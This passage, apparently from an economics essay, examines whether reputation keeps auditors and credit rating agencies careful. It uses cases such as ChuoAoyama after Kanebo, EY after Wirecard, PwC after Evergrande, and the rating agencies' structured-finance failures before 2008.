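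"Forced" is too strong, because the FSA did not strictly enforce the rule, and 99 clients went without an auditor for two months. About 300 brought in a firm from outside PwC's network that year, and roughly two thirds of those went back to Misuzu. There is also little sign that clients left because they expected the firm to collapse, as many of Andersen's did after the indictment. The FSA timed the suspension to begin after the busy reporting season, the accountants' institute urged rivals not to poach clients, and ChuoAoyama's partners stayed.

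The timing of the departures fits the reputation argument less well. Kanebo dropped ChuoAoyama in July 2004 and admitted the scale of the fraud in April 2005, and the accountants were arrested that September. ChuoAoyama had 471 clients in the sample in fiscal 2004 and 469 in fiscal 2005. Of the 155 clients that eventually left for Aarata or another firm, ten left between February and April 2006, before the order. The other 145 left in May, June and July, though about 52 of these probably moved to Aarata when it opened on 1 July. In Murase and colleagues' wider group, only 30 clients changed auditors in the two years to spring 2006. The early leavers they could analyse were smaller than the clients that stayed and tended to have low profits and fast-growing assets, so they were not the companies with the most reason to want an auditor with a good reputation.

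But as with Andersen's clients, the dates may not show when companies decided to leave. Most listed Japanese companies end their financial year in March and need shareholders to approve a new auditor at the annual meeting in June. In June 2005 clients knew that Kanebo's accounts were false, but prosecutors had not yet arrested the accountants. By the June 2006 meetings they had seen the arrests, the guilty pleas and the suspension. A company that lost faith in ChuoAoyama in September 2005 may have waited until June to leave, and its departure would then look like a reaction to the FSA. The timing of the meetings also weakens Skinner and Srinivasan's evidence that clients did not expect the firm to close. They note that no client left between September and mid-December 2006, but few companies would have switched auditors in those months anyway.

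Clients also learned something from the order about audit quality that they could not have found out themselves. In June 2006 Japan's Certified Public Accountants and Auditing Oversight Board reported that ChuoAoyama had done too little in response to its past scandals and that its checks on individual audits relied mainly on one reviewing partner, who sometimes did not examine them in depth. Clients may have cared about audit quality all along but lacked the evidence to act on. If so, reputation did work in Japan, but only after prosecutors had established who was to blame and a regulator had inspected the firm.

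It was less clear that the other large firms were better. According to the FSA's minutes of an advisory council meeting (2006), on 7 July the agency instructed all four of them to improve, after inspecting each. That gave clients a respectable reason to stay with ChuoAoyama.

### Share prices in Tokyo

Skinner and Srinivasan also measured the clients' abnormal returns over three trading days around each of eleven dates, from Kanebo's dismissal of the firm to the suspension. The returns averaged about −0.15% a day, which the researchers call small, but this adds up to about −5% over the 33 days. More than half of that came in the three days around PwC's dispatch of foreign auditors in February 2006, and none of the other ten dates shows a clear effect by itself.

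Even the 5% is doubtful, because the researchers' average gave every client equal weight, while very large companies dominate the Tokyo index. A bad few days for smaller companies could therefore look like distrust of ChuoAoyama. When the researchers compared the clients with companies that used other auditors, the shortfall shrank to 0.03% a day, or about 1% in all, which could easily be due to chance.

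Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that bad news about ChuoAoyama's audits significantly lowered the share prices of its clients and, to a lesser extent, those of clients of the other large audit firms. Skinner and Srinivasan had found similar falls with a simple average, but the evidence weakened once they allowed for shares tending to move together on the same day.

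The fall among rivals' clients could mean that the scandal made investors doubt auditors in general. The Japan Times' *A matter of trust in the market* (2006) described such a loss of public trust after a series of falsification cases. If so, comparing ChuoAoyama's clients with rivals' clients understates the distrust of ChuoAoyama. Careful auditors would also bear some of the harm caused by a lax one, which would give the lax one less reason to improve.

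### KPMG after ComROAD

Germany provides a second test in which auditors gave shareholders little insurance, because German law limited what shareholders could recover from them. ComROAD, a small German maker of vehicle navigation systems, was once worth €1.2 billion on the Neuer Markt, a stock exchange segment for young companies. KPMG approved its accounts for 1998, 1999 and 2000. ComROAD (2002) disclosed that 63%, 86% and 97% of its reported revenue in those years had come through VT Electronics, a Hong Kong company. Special auditors found no evidence that VT Electronics had ever existed. For 2001, they could confirm only €1.3 million of the €93.6 million in reported sales to ComROAD's main trading partners and within Germany (ComROAD, *Findings of the special audit*, 2002).

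Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that KPMG's other German clients had abnormal returns of −3% around the main ComROAD news. The falls were larger for companies likely to have a greater need for a good audit. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG in 2002.

Most of those clients were small and had recently gone public, like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have wanted to be rid of them because they were the most likely to produce another scandal. That explanation fits ChuoAoyama less well, since it was trying to keep its market share and lost large clients. The German share prices are better evidence than the Japanese ones, because the news about KPMG came out gradually in the press rather than through a suspension, so the 3% fall cannot reflect the trouble of finding a temporary auditor. Some of the fall may reflect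 doubts about young technology companies, several of which were correcting their accounts that spring.

KPMG helped to expose its own failure at ComROAD. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2002) says that when KPMG questioned ComROAD's managers, they could not produce an address or telephone number for their main customer. KPMG withdrew its opinions on all three years' accounts and then resigned in February 2002, according to Accountancy Age's *KPMG dragged into German fraud* (2002). The commentary criticised KPMG for not telling shareholders why it was leaving or what it had found. A fuller explanation would have drawn attention to the audits in which KPMG had missed the same thing. An auditor that discovers its own mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it, and that reason is stronger the more its reputation is worth.

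## EY after Wirecard, PwC after Evergrande, and the average audit scandal

Most auditors survive their scandals, so Arthur Andersen and ChuoAoyama, which did not, may be poor guides to what an auditor can expect when outsiders find it lax. After Andersen's collapse, only four international accounting networks were large enough to audit most multinational companies: Deloitte, EY (the current name of Ernst & Young), KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. Two of them have since approved the accounts of companies that collapsed in enormous frauds, EY in Germany and PwC in China. Regulators punished both firms but did not close them.

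### EY Germany and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a payments company based in Munich, became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). Shareholders are suing over its accounts for 2014 to 2018, all of which EY approved. EY first withheld approval in the summer of 2020, for the 2019 accounts. Overlooking missing cash is embarrassing for an auditor, because it can ask the bank that supposedly holds the money. A court judgment published by WPK (2026), the German chamber of auditors, cites an auditor whom parliament appointed to investigate. He could not understand how EY had given the 2016 accounts a clean opinion and concluded that its auditors had made serious errors.

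The German audit oversight body, APAS, took almost three years to announce a penalty. In April 2023 it found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients "of public interest", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. EY could still renew existing contracts (Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000 (Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*). APAS did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently.

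The ban probably cost EY much more than the fine. EY's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025) reports revenue of €851.8 million for the German audit firm in the year to June 2025, so the fine equals about five hours' revenue. Audits of public-interest companies and their groups brought in €162 million of that. European rules require these companies to change auditors periodically. If each one stays for ten years, an audit firm loses about a tenth of them annually, and two years without replacements would leave it with about a fifth fewer. For EY, that would mean losing about €32 million a year in fees.

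Commerzbank, the state-owned development bank KfW and the asset manager DWS, all large clients, had turned away from EY before APAS penalised it. These departures are better evidence than the Japanese case that bad news about an auditor can drive clients away without an official finding, because few clients had left ChuoAoyama before the regulator acted. But distrust of EY's audits may not be the only reason these clients left. DWS funds had bought Wirecard shares worth hundreds of millions, and DWS sued EY. A company suing an audit firm has reasons to avoid hiring it even if it thinks the firm's other audits are good.

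DWS has since chosen EY as its group auditor for the 2026 financial year while still suing it, according to FinTelegram's *DWS Picks EY as Auditor*, a report on a financial news site. Mazars was to audit the DWS subsidiaries that are suing. DWS may believe that EY has improved since Wirecard, or it may have had few other firms to choose from. FinTelegram dates the end of the ban to March 2026, almost three years after APAS announced the ban. In December 2024, the biotechnology group Qiagen had already become EY's first new audit client since the scandal from the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies (Financial Times' *EY wins first Dax audit client since Wirecard scandal* (2024)).

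How much business EY lost in between is hard to establish, because it moved its tax, consulting and deal advice into separate companies in February 2024 and warns that its revenue figures are not comparable with earlier ones. The Big Four's combined share of the German audit and tax market has slipped slightly, to 50.1%, but Lünendonk's *Wirtschaftsprüfung und Steuerberatung* (2026) attributes the shift to causes such as changes of auditor among public-interest companies, new technology and mergers among mid-sized firms. EY's standing seems to have fallen and then recovered. WGMB (2026), a research company in Bonn, ranked it seventh in Germany for audit work in 2024, behind three much smaller firms, and fourth in 2026.

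Shareholders have had less success making EY pay. About 50,000 of them filed claims totalling €8.5 billion against Wirecard's estate, which held only about €650 million (Fiedler 2025, *BGH*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled that they could not claim as ordinary creditors. EY became the main target because, unlike Wirecard's former managers, it is solvent.

Many investors wanted to pursue EY through a model proceeding, in which a court settles the questions common to many lawsuits. A Bavarian court ruled in February 2025 that claims against EY did not belong there, because Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the false accounts. *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice has upheld that ruling. Investors can still sue EY individually for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers want to revive the suits that courts had suspended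 (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026)). The law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026) describes a related ruling that a court should not have suspended a suit by a bank that had lent to Wirecard.

Even the criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive is unfinished, with a verdict due on 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026). When an EY partner was deciding in 2017 how hard to examine Wirecard's cash, any damages the firm might pay were about ten years away. At 5% interest, that delay makes damages almost two fifths less of a deterrent, even if they are certain.

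### PwC's firm in mainland China

PwC's mainland Chinese firm, PwC Zhong Tian, audited Hengda Real Estate, the main subsidiary of the property developer Evergrande. Hengda inflated its revenue and profits in 2019 and 2020 by booking sales early, according to Caixin Global's *PwC China Hit With Record $62 Million Penalty for Evergrande Auditing Scandal* (2024). China's securities regulator fined Hengda about 4.18 billion yuan in May 2024 (Zhou, *PwC unit fined in Evergrande accounting fraud*, 2024).

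On 13 September 2024, the finance ministry and the securities regulator penalised PwC Zhong Tian for its audits of Hengda for 2018 to 2020 (King & Spalding's *Chinese Ministry of Finance and China Securities Regulatory Commission Issue Administrative Penalties* (2024)). They took 441 million yuan ($62 million) in fines and confiscated income, suspended the firm for six months and closed its Guangzhou branch. Eleven accountants also received penalties, and four of them lost their licences.

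The Chinese regulators were clearer than APAS about who was to blame. Zhu and Xie report in *China hits PwC with six month ban and large fine* that the securities regulator found PwC Zhong Tian "turned a blind eye" to the fraud and "even condoned" it. PwC's international network said the audits "fell unacceptably below the standards we expect" of its member firms (PwC, 2024).

Clients were already leaving PwC when the regulators announced the penalties, according to ABC News' *China hands PwC a 6-month ban and fine*. Days later, Caixin Global's *PricewaterhouseCoopers Zhongtian Faces Heavy Fines and Multiple Impacts* (2024) reported that the firm was steadily losing old clients and struggling to win new ones.

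The early departures came before PwC was punished, but not necessarily before any official finding. From May, every client could read that accounts PwC had approved were false. Many of China's largest companies are also state-owned, and their managers may have wanted to leave PwC before the government punished it, whatever they thought of its work.

Departures after 13 September are even weaker evidence of lost trust. PwC Zhong Tian could not sign off any accounts until March 2025, and Chinese companies close their books in December. A client that needed an audit report in January or February had to find another auditor, even if it was happy with PwC. Japan's regulator had suspended ChuoAoyama for two months in summer to avoid this problem. In Germany, APAS let EY's existing clients stay, so those that left after the ban did so by choice or because rotation rules required it.

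### 110 ordinary scandals

*The consequences of reputation-damaging events for Big Four auditors* (Ege, Wang and Xu, 2025) examines 110 events between 2007 and 2019 that damaged the reputation of one of the American Big Four firms and attracted media coverage. It finds no systematic evidence that investors reacted badly. The auditors lost more clients than chance would explain, but the losses were short-lived and "economically negligible".

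As economic theory predicts, the losses were larger in more competitive markets, where clients had more replacement auditors and lower switching costs, and where the local office had more reputation to lose. This suggests that the study picked up a real reputational effect rather than noise, but the effect was small even in these conditions.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Does the Business Press Inform Investors of the Value of Big 4* (Ege, Wang and Xu, 2020), gives a better idea of the events involved. They searched a database of American business news for stories mainly about one of the four firms rather than a client, which makes it easier to tell a reaction to the auditor from a reaction to the client's own troubles. They found 55 events from 2008 to 2017, including alleged audit failures, insider trading, breaches of independence rules, the sale of tax shelters and illegal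 hiring. Some bad press has little to do with auditing, such as the 2017 headlines about PwC's part in the announcement of the wrong best picture at the Oscars. An average across such varied news may hide a stronger reaction to serious audit failures.

The earlier paper found that harsher coverage hurt clients' share prices. Clients' three-day abnormal returns were 0.068 percentage points lower after events at the 75th percentile for the number of negative words in the coverage than after events at the 25th. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $6.8 million. KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% after the ComROAD fraud, more than 40 times as much. The later study, with twice as many events, found no systematic fall. Even the effect found in the earlier paper would do little to deter an auditor.

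The lack of a reaction is especially surprising because American investors can sue auditors, so the insurance effect should also have lowered clients' share prices.

Investors may be ignoring useful information. In the earlier paper, when a firm's audits received bad press, its clients' accounts were more likely to contain misstatements. Audit firms seem more attentive to this coverage than investors are, since University of Arkansas' *Study Finds 'Big 4' Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* reports that they respond to it.

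Damage is easier to detect at the office that did the work. Acito, Pittman and Truelson found that after a listed client restates its accounts, the Big Four office that audited it loses on average 5% of its share of the private-client market the following year. According to the 2015 draft by Francis, Mehta and Zhao, an office also finds it harder to keep or attract clients after a major client in an industry leaves voluntarily. These penalties fall closer to the people who chose to be lax than a nationwide loss of trust would, which helps with the problem of Andersen's Houston office.

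But local penalties do not always fall on lax auditors. *Audit Firm Reputational Consequences of Alleged Non-Accounting Misconduct by Clients* (Donelson, Ege and Leiby) studied lawsuits that accused clients of misconduct unrelated to their accounts. Fees still fell for about a year at the offices that audited those clients, especially where the suits were severe and the clients paying the fees had more bargaining power. Such a penalty shows that reputation matters to an audit office, but it does not make the office more careful. If outsiders punish careful and lax offices equally often, d in the formula is zero.

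### Why clients stay

About 90% of clients stay with an audit office after its reputation suffers, according to research by Zhao, Cheng and Michas described in CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?*. Zhao says they stay because the drawbacks of switching often outweigh the benefits. A new auditor has to learn the business, and the handover may go wrong. Not all of the remaining 10% left out of distrust, since every year some companies change auditors for other reasons.

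Clients that stay with the auditor issue 5% to 10% more management forecasts, which are voluntary predictions of figures such as earnings or sales, while clients that switch auditors show no similar increase. Clients that many financial analysts follow also add detail on revenue and costs. Companies in highly competitive industries are less likely to issue extra forecasts because these could help their rivals. The extra forecasts seem to reduce the damage to the client's share returns and cost of raising money, and in some cases remove it entirely.

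So investors do discount accounts audited by a tainted office, since its clients would otherwise have nothing to make up for. Investors can do this and still not react to nationwide news about the Big Four, because they learn more about a company's accounts from trouble at its own audit office. But the client now has to restore trust, and the auditor keeps the client. If a few extra forecasts can repair most of the harm, clients that stay also have less reason to insist on the lower fees that Arruñada expected.

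The threat of losing clients deters an auditor much less when most of them stay. In the earlier example, a bond of 25 was enough to deter a lapse if every client left for good. Suppose instead that 10% of clients leave, the auditor replaces them after two years, and fees do not change. At an interest rate of 5%, the auditor loses about 0.9% of the value of its future rents, so those rents would have to be worth nearly 2,700 to deter the same lapse.

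### Only four firms to choose from

A company that wants to leave one of the Big Four may find one or more of the other three unavailable, for reasons Ege and colleagues list in their earlier paper. Independence rules bar a firm from auditing a company if it sells the company certain consulting services, or if it owes one of the company's directors an unfunded pension, which depends on the firm's survival. Competitors may also not want to share an auditor, and Coca-Cola and PepsiCo deliberately use different ones. Suppose a company wants to leave EY, but Deloitte runs its computer systems and KPMG audits its main competitor. Only PwC is left, and PwC can probably guess that when it quotes a fee.

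Choosing a smaller auditor is often impractical. Some loan contracts require a Big Four firm, and investors may take a move to a smaller one as a bad sign. The largest companies may also be too complex for a smaller firm to audit. WPK's *Marktstrukturanalyse 2024* (2025) shows how much smaller the other firms are in Germany. At the end of 2024, KPMG's main German firm had 989 qualified auditors, PwC's 925, Deloitte's 598 and EY's 531, while the next largest, BDO, had 267. Fifty German firms audited public-interest companies that year, but 29 of them had ten auditors or fewer.

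Companies also might not get a better audit by switching from one large firm to another. American clients of the Big Four announced 393 restatements in 2016, 297 in 2017 and 234 in 2018, and each of the four firms had clients among them. In Germany, EY reports that APAS found at least one fault in 10 of the 20 EY audits it inspected from 2021 to 2023. Across all the firms inspected, the yearly share of audits with faults ranged from 31% to 53%. Wirecard aside, a German company would have had little reason to think EY was worse than average.

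Regulators have a similar problem, since closing one of the Big Four would leave three. If EY's German firm had closed at the end of 2024, its three large rivals would have needed 21% more qualified auditors to replace its auditors. Many of EY's staff would presumably have moved to them, as Andersen's did, but companies would still have had one fewer firm to choose from. APAS may have had other reasons for letting EY keep its existing clients, but a harsher order would have punished those clients too.

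DeAngelo argued that a large auditor should be more careful because it has more clients to lose. But its size and the scarcity of alternatives also make it harder for those clients to switch. A large firm has less to fear from a scandal if its clients cannot easily leave and its regulator does not want it to close.

### The scandals that people remember

Arthur Andersen's is the best-known audit scandal largely because the firm collapsed. Anyone who judges the power of reputation from famous cases will overestimate it, because a scandal in which an auditor loses a few clients for a year soon drops out of the news. The sample of 110 American events reduces this bias somewhat, though it still includes only failures that surfaced and attracted the press.

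None of those 110 events destroyed a Big Four firm, but this does not prove that the risk is negligible. If each event had carried the same independent chance of ruin, the probability of 110 survivals in a row would be below 5% only if that chance were above 2.7%. That is about twice the 1.3% at which Andersen should have refused to give in to Enron, so a partner cannot tell from this record whether the risk from the next scandal is above or below the level that should make the firm careful.

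The record could also understate how well reputation works, but the largest frauds make this less convincing. If auditors are most careful where a failure would ruin them, the scandals that still occur will mostly be ones they can survive, and the average punishment will look mild. Yet the record includes the largest frauds. Large auditors approved the false accounts of Enron, Kanebo, Wirecard and Hengda, in each case for more than one year.

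## Credit rating agencies and the structured-finance ratings that failed

An accounting scandal usually concerns one client, but in 2007 and 2008 the three large credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, turned out to be wrong about thousands of securities at once. Investors had few alternatives because these three accounted for 98% of all outstanding ratings from SEC-recognised agencies, according to Hunt's *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009).

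### What the agencies were rating

S&P rates debt on a scale from AAA for the safest to D for debt already in default. Debt rated BBB− or above is investment grade, and the rest is commonly called junk. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' books. The agencies began charging the borrower in the early 1970s, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to read a rating without paying, as Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the research. The usual fee on a new corporate bond is 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on $200 million. The borrower learns the likely rating first and pays a second fee only if it wants the agency to publish it. It can therefore ask several agencies and publish the highest rating, a practice known as rating shopping.

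Structured finance turns loans into securities. To make a mortgage-backed security, an investment bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The senior tranche is paid first and the junior tranche last, so the junior tranche absorbs the first losses. Suppose the pool loses 2.5% of its value in ordinary times and 20% in a national housing crash. A senior tranche that loses nothing until the pool has lost 15% is safe in ordinary times, even though some borrowers default. In a crash it loses money, and so does every other senior tranche built the same way.

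A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the pooling and tranching with tranches instead of mortgages. It might hold BBB tranches from 100 different mortgage pools, each absorbing its own pool's losses between 5% and 10%. If one pool suffers heavy losses, the other 99 tranches still pay, and the CDO's senior tranche, rated AAA, is unharmed. But if a crash causes losses of 20% in every pool, all 100 BBB tranches are worthless, and so is the AAA tranche. The AAA rating is right only if the pools are unlikely to fail together.

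For a long time, investment-grade structured securities rarely defaulted. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, reports that an average of 0.02% of them defaulted each year from 1981 to 2006, and 0.15% in the worst year. In 2008 the rate was 1.03%, about fifty times the average. The rate for investment-grade corporate bonds rose only from an average of 0.10% to 0.41%, no higher than in 2002.

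The downgrades were far more widespread than the defaults. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007 alone, and S&P downgraded over 8,000 securities on a single day the following January. According to the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), by April 2010 the agencies had cut to junk 93% of the AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007. The agencies' opinion of these securities had changed drastically, even though investors did not necessarily lose everything.

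### "Depends on our reputation"

Moody's (2008) told a Senate committee that its success "depends on our reputation for issuing objective and accurate ratings". This bond argument is, on its face, stronger for a rating agency than it was for Andersen. Enron's fees were 1.3% of Andersen's American revenue, while a $100,000 fee was about 0.004% of Moody's revenue in 2007, so no single rating could be worth a scandal.

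The agencies also earned large rents. Moody's profits quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and it had the highest profit margin in the S&P 500 for five years in a row, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing record, *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (2009). Klein and Leffler's reasoning implies that a firm with so much to lose would be very careful.

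But Moody's and S&P each used a few models to rate about 10,000 mortgage-backed securities over 2006 and 2007. A lenient assumption in a model affects every rating that depends on it, so the gain from laxity was the income from a whole line of business. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and Levin attributes most of the increase to complex products. Löffler found that structured finance brought in more revenue for Moody's than the entire traditional rating business in each year from 2005 to 2007.

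### When a good name is worth spending

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined the agencies' defence in a formal model with two types of agency. A committed agency always tells the truth, even when it loses money by doing so. An opportunistic agency publishes whichever rating will earn it the most over time. Outsiders cannot tell which type an agency is, and its reputation is the probability they assign to its being committed.

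In each period the agency examines a complex product. Good products always repay and bad ones always default. If the agency refuses to rate a bad product highly, nobody finances it and the agency earns no fee. If the agency does rate it highly, the agency collects the fee, but the product defaults and everybody learns that the agency lied. The agency then loses all its future income, including income from simpler work such as rating corporate bonds.

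Reputation grows with each period that passes without such a default, and it grows fastest when outsiders are unsure about the agency. If 60% of products are bad and investors believe that an opportunistic agency would pass half of those, they expect it to have a 30% chance of a default in any period, and a committed agency to have none. One period without a default then raises an agency's reputation from 50% to 59%, but from 95% only to 96%.

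A hypothetical example shows why other income matters. Suppose the fee for a high rating is 10, and the agency values income in the next period at 0.6 of income today, so that receiving 1 in every future period is worth 1.5 now. An honest agency earns the fee only on the 40% of products that are good, so it averages 4 a period, and its future income is worth 6 now. If it has no other income, it will lie, because giving a bad product a high rating earns it 10 today. If it also earns 10 a period from rating corporate bonds, its future income is worth 21 now, and it tells the truth.

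Now suppose the market for the complex product grows fivefold while the bond business stays the same. Lying then earns 50, while the future income from staying honest is worth 45. The value of the agency's reputation has more than doubled, but the gain from lying has grown fivefold, so an agency that used to be honest starts to lie. With these figures, honesty pays only if simpler work supplies at least 40% of an honest agency's income.

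Mathis and colleagues prove the general version of this. Reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Where complex products are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency is lax at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates every rating it can. The most trusted agency is the most dangerous because investors pay more attention to its ratings, which lets it charge more for a high one, and because it has little trust left to gain from another honest rating. An agency that investors half distrust has more reason to be honest, since its high ratings fetch less and a clean record still improves its reputation.

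In the resulting cycle, an opportunistic agency is fairly strict while investors doubt it, and its fees rise as they come to trust it. It then starts approving bad products, and the defaults come when investors trust it most. In the model, one default puts the agency out of business, although real agencies have stayed in business after defaults.

Mathis and colleagues show that, other things being equal, the share of subprime securities that the three agencies rated AAA rose over the eight years before their article. That fits the model, but it would also fit a sincere mistake, since an agency that believed house prices could only go up would have seen less and less risk in mortgages. According to Jeon and Lovo, Fitch's model in 2007 assumed constantly rising house prices and broke down if they fell by 2%.

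*Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) questions whether an agency caught lying about complex products would lose its other business. Moody's income from structured finance dropped sharply after the crisis, but its other rating income dipped only slightly and was soon growing again. If the agency in the model's example keeps its bond business whatever happens, it weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 6, and it lies no matter how much it earns from bonds. Simpler work keeps an agency honest only if dishonesty elsewhere puts that work at risk.

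Elamin also argues that what matters is whether anyone can check a rating, and that reputation is the wrong explanation. In Elamin's model, if nobody can verify ratings, no agency is fully honest, however patient it is. If there is some chance that investors will learn the truth about each rating, a sufficiently patient agency is honest. Outsiders can compare a corporate bond's rating with the company's accounts, and stock analysts do this for a living, but the prospectus for a structured product often gave only general information about the loans in the pool.

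Elamin explains well why the agencies did better with bonds, but the explanation is less of an alternative to reputation than Elamin suggests. The checking works because an agency caught in a lie loses future business. Elamin adds that bad ratings of structured products were much less likely than bad bond ratings to surface and be attributed to the agency, even though the same agencies issued both under the same names.

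### No record to lose

Hunt, writing in the Columbia Business Law Review, thinks that reputation can fail to discipline agencies as soon as a new kind of security appears. No agency has a reputation for rating it well yet, so an agency that knows it will do the job badly has no reputation in that market to lose. Bad ratings might still damage trust in its other ratings, but the agency will accept that if the new market is big enough. Investors can rationally rely on such ratings, provided that agencies rate new products well enough on average.

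Bankers had been selling tranched mortgage securities since the 1980s, but those backed by subprime mortgages became important only after 2000. The excellent default record up to 2006 was based largely on other loans. Levin says that traditional 30-year mortgages had default rates of 1% to 2%, and that the agencies had no data on how the riskier types would perform over time.

Hunt's argument depends on the agency knowing that its ratings are poor, because an agency that overestimates its own ability is not choosing to be lax. At least some people at S&P knew. In 2001 Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's ratings of mortgage-backed securities, had to rate an early CDO and asked for data on the individual home loans behind it. A managing director replied that any such request was "totally unreasonable" and that Raiter must produce an estimate anyway.

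The two theories seem to disagree about whether the agencies had a good reputation to exploit. I think both are partly right, because the agencies used the same letter grades for old and new products and presented the ratings as comparable.

The agencies had earned investors' trust on corporate bonds, and investors extended that trust to structured securities, which had a very different record. Moody's revenue after the crisis shows that the agencies could profit from their old reputation in the new market without risking much of their old business.

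Hunt proposes that an agency hand back its profits on a new type of product if its ratings turn out to be poor, unless it disclosed their low quality at the time. This would give agencies something to lose from the first day and would not depend on anyone's trust, but it would not help if a product failed only after the agency had closed or changed hands.

### How caring about reputation can distort a rating

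A concern with reputation can produce bad ratings even without conflicts of interest. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano 2012) models an agency that nobody bribes and that cares only about looking competent. The agency has both public and private information, and only the agency knows whether its private information is precise or noisy.

Suppose everybody believes a security is 95% likely to be sound, and the agency's own analysis, which is right 80% of the time, comes out negative. The security is still 83% likely to be sound, so an agency that wants to avoid a visible mistake gives it a good rating, and investors never learn that the analysis pointed the other way. If most securities of this type are sound, the agency looks competent. Mariano suggests that something like this happened before the crisis, when many investors regarded mortgage securities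 as conservative investments and high ratings matched their expectations.

The distortion can also go in other directions. When public opinion is only weakly favourable, an agency without competitors may be too harsh, because investors are more likely to notice a mistake in a good rating than in a bad one. An agency that fears replacement may contradict public opinion to seem well informed, or give too many good ratings so that the borrower has no reason to hire a rival for a second opinion. In a summary for VoxEU, Mariano calls the three errors being too conformist, too conservative and too bold.

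### Laxity or an honest mistake

The agencies' main defence after the crisis was that they had been as surprised as everyone else. *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, given to the Senate in 2010 by the head of Moody's, says that neither Moody's nor most other observers had fully anticipated how severe the fall in housing would be. This is probably true, and it made the agencies harder to blame. When all the ratings fail together in a national crash, each agency can point to the crash and to two competitors that made the same mistake.

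But honest error can't fully explain the failure, because the agencies also avoided finding out how bad their ratings were. In July 2006 S&P adopted a new model that required 40% more protection against losses for BBB subprime securities. It did not retest securities it had already rated, and neither did Moody's after strengthening its own model. Levin argues that retesting would probably have led to downgrades and angry clients. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of its model would have been ready months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the figures for subprime and some other mortgages "to preserve market share".

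McDaniel had been franker with his board in October 2007. He told them that the market undervalued good ratings and that "in some sectors it actually penalizes quality", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades. The hearing record of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform includes this account.

Studies of the ratings themselves also suggest that the agencies were lax. Elamin reports that Griffin and Tang compared CDO ratings with the results of the agencies' own models and found that the agencies had adjusted the ratings upwards. An adjustment can reflect legitimate judgement, so it does not prove laxity. But the SEC found that the agencies had not documented their reasons for such adjustments, which makes them hard to defend as careful judgement.

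Becker and Milbourn studied how Fitch's growth into a serious competitor affected ratings, using its market share to measure the competition Moody's and S&P faced. According to Jeon and Lovo, the two older agencies gave higher ratings as Fitch grew, and their ratings became less informative. This fits McLennan and Park's model, in which competition reduces the rents that make honesty worthwhile. Competition does not always have this effect. When S&P entered the market for rating insurers, where A. M. Best had been the only agency, it applied stricter standards than Best.

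Rating shopping seems to have played a smaller part. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which suggests that some issuers had hidden less favourable opinions. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies.

The most telling evidence comes from *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, in which Baghai and Becker studied S&P after a procedural mistake shut it out of a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Most of these securities have ratings from more than one agency, so they could compare S&P with its competitors on the same deals. S&P became more lenient than its competitors and recovered some of its lost business at the same time.

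The timing does not prove that leniency won the clients back. But if it did, losing clients over its damaged reputation pushed S&P toward more lenient ratings. In the simple bond argument, an auditor that loses clients has to regain the trust of the people who rely on its audits. S&P, however, needed issuers to hire it, and issuers could value a generous rating as much as a believable one. The same problem arises for AI evaluators paid by developers.

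### What the agencies lost

Investors did sometimes punish Moody's. On 21 May 2008 it announced that it was investigating errors that might have given some structured products undeserved AAA ratings, and its shares fell by 15%, cutting its market value by $1.7 billion. Löffler also examined how Moody's shares responded to its ordinary rating decisions over twelve years. They fell by an average of about 0.4% on the 90 days when it reversed a rating change made within the previous three months, a total of 31% of its market value.

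Defaults by highly rated borrowers had no such consistent effect, although a default is a more serious failure than a reversal for people who rely on ratings. Investors may dislike reversals because many funds must buy or sell when a rating changes. But penalizing reversals gives an agency a reason to leave a doubtful rating unchanged.

The legal penalties came late. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million in January 2017. Moody's payment was more than its entire 2007 profit of $701 million. But at an interest rate of 5%, the same payment due ten years later would have counted as only about $530 million in a decision made in 2007, or roughly nine months' profit.

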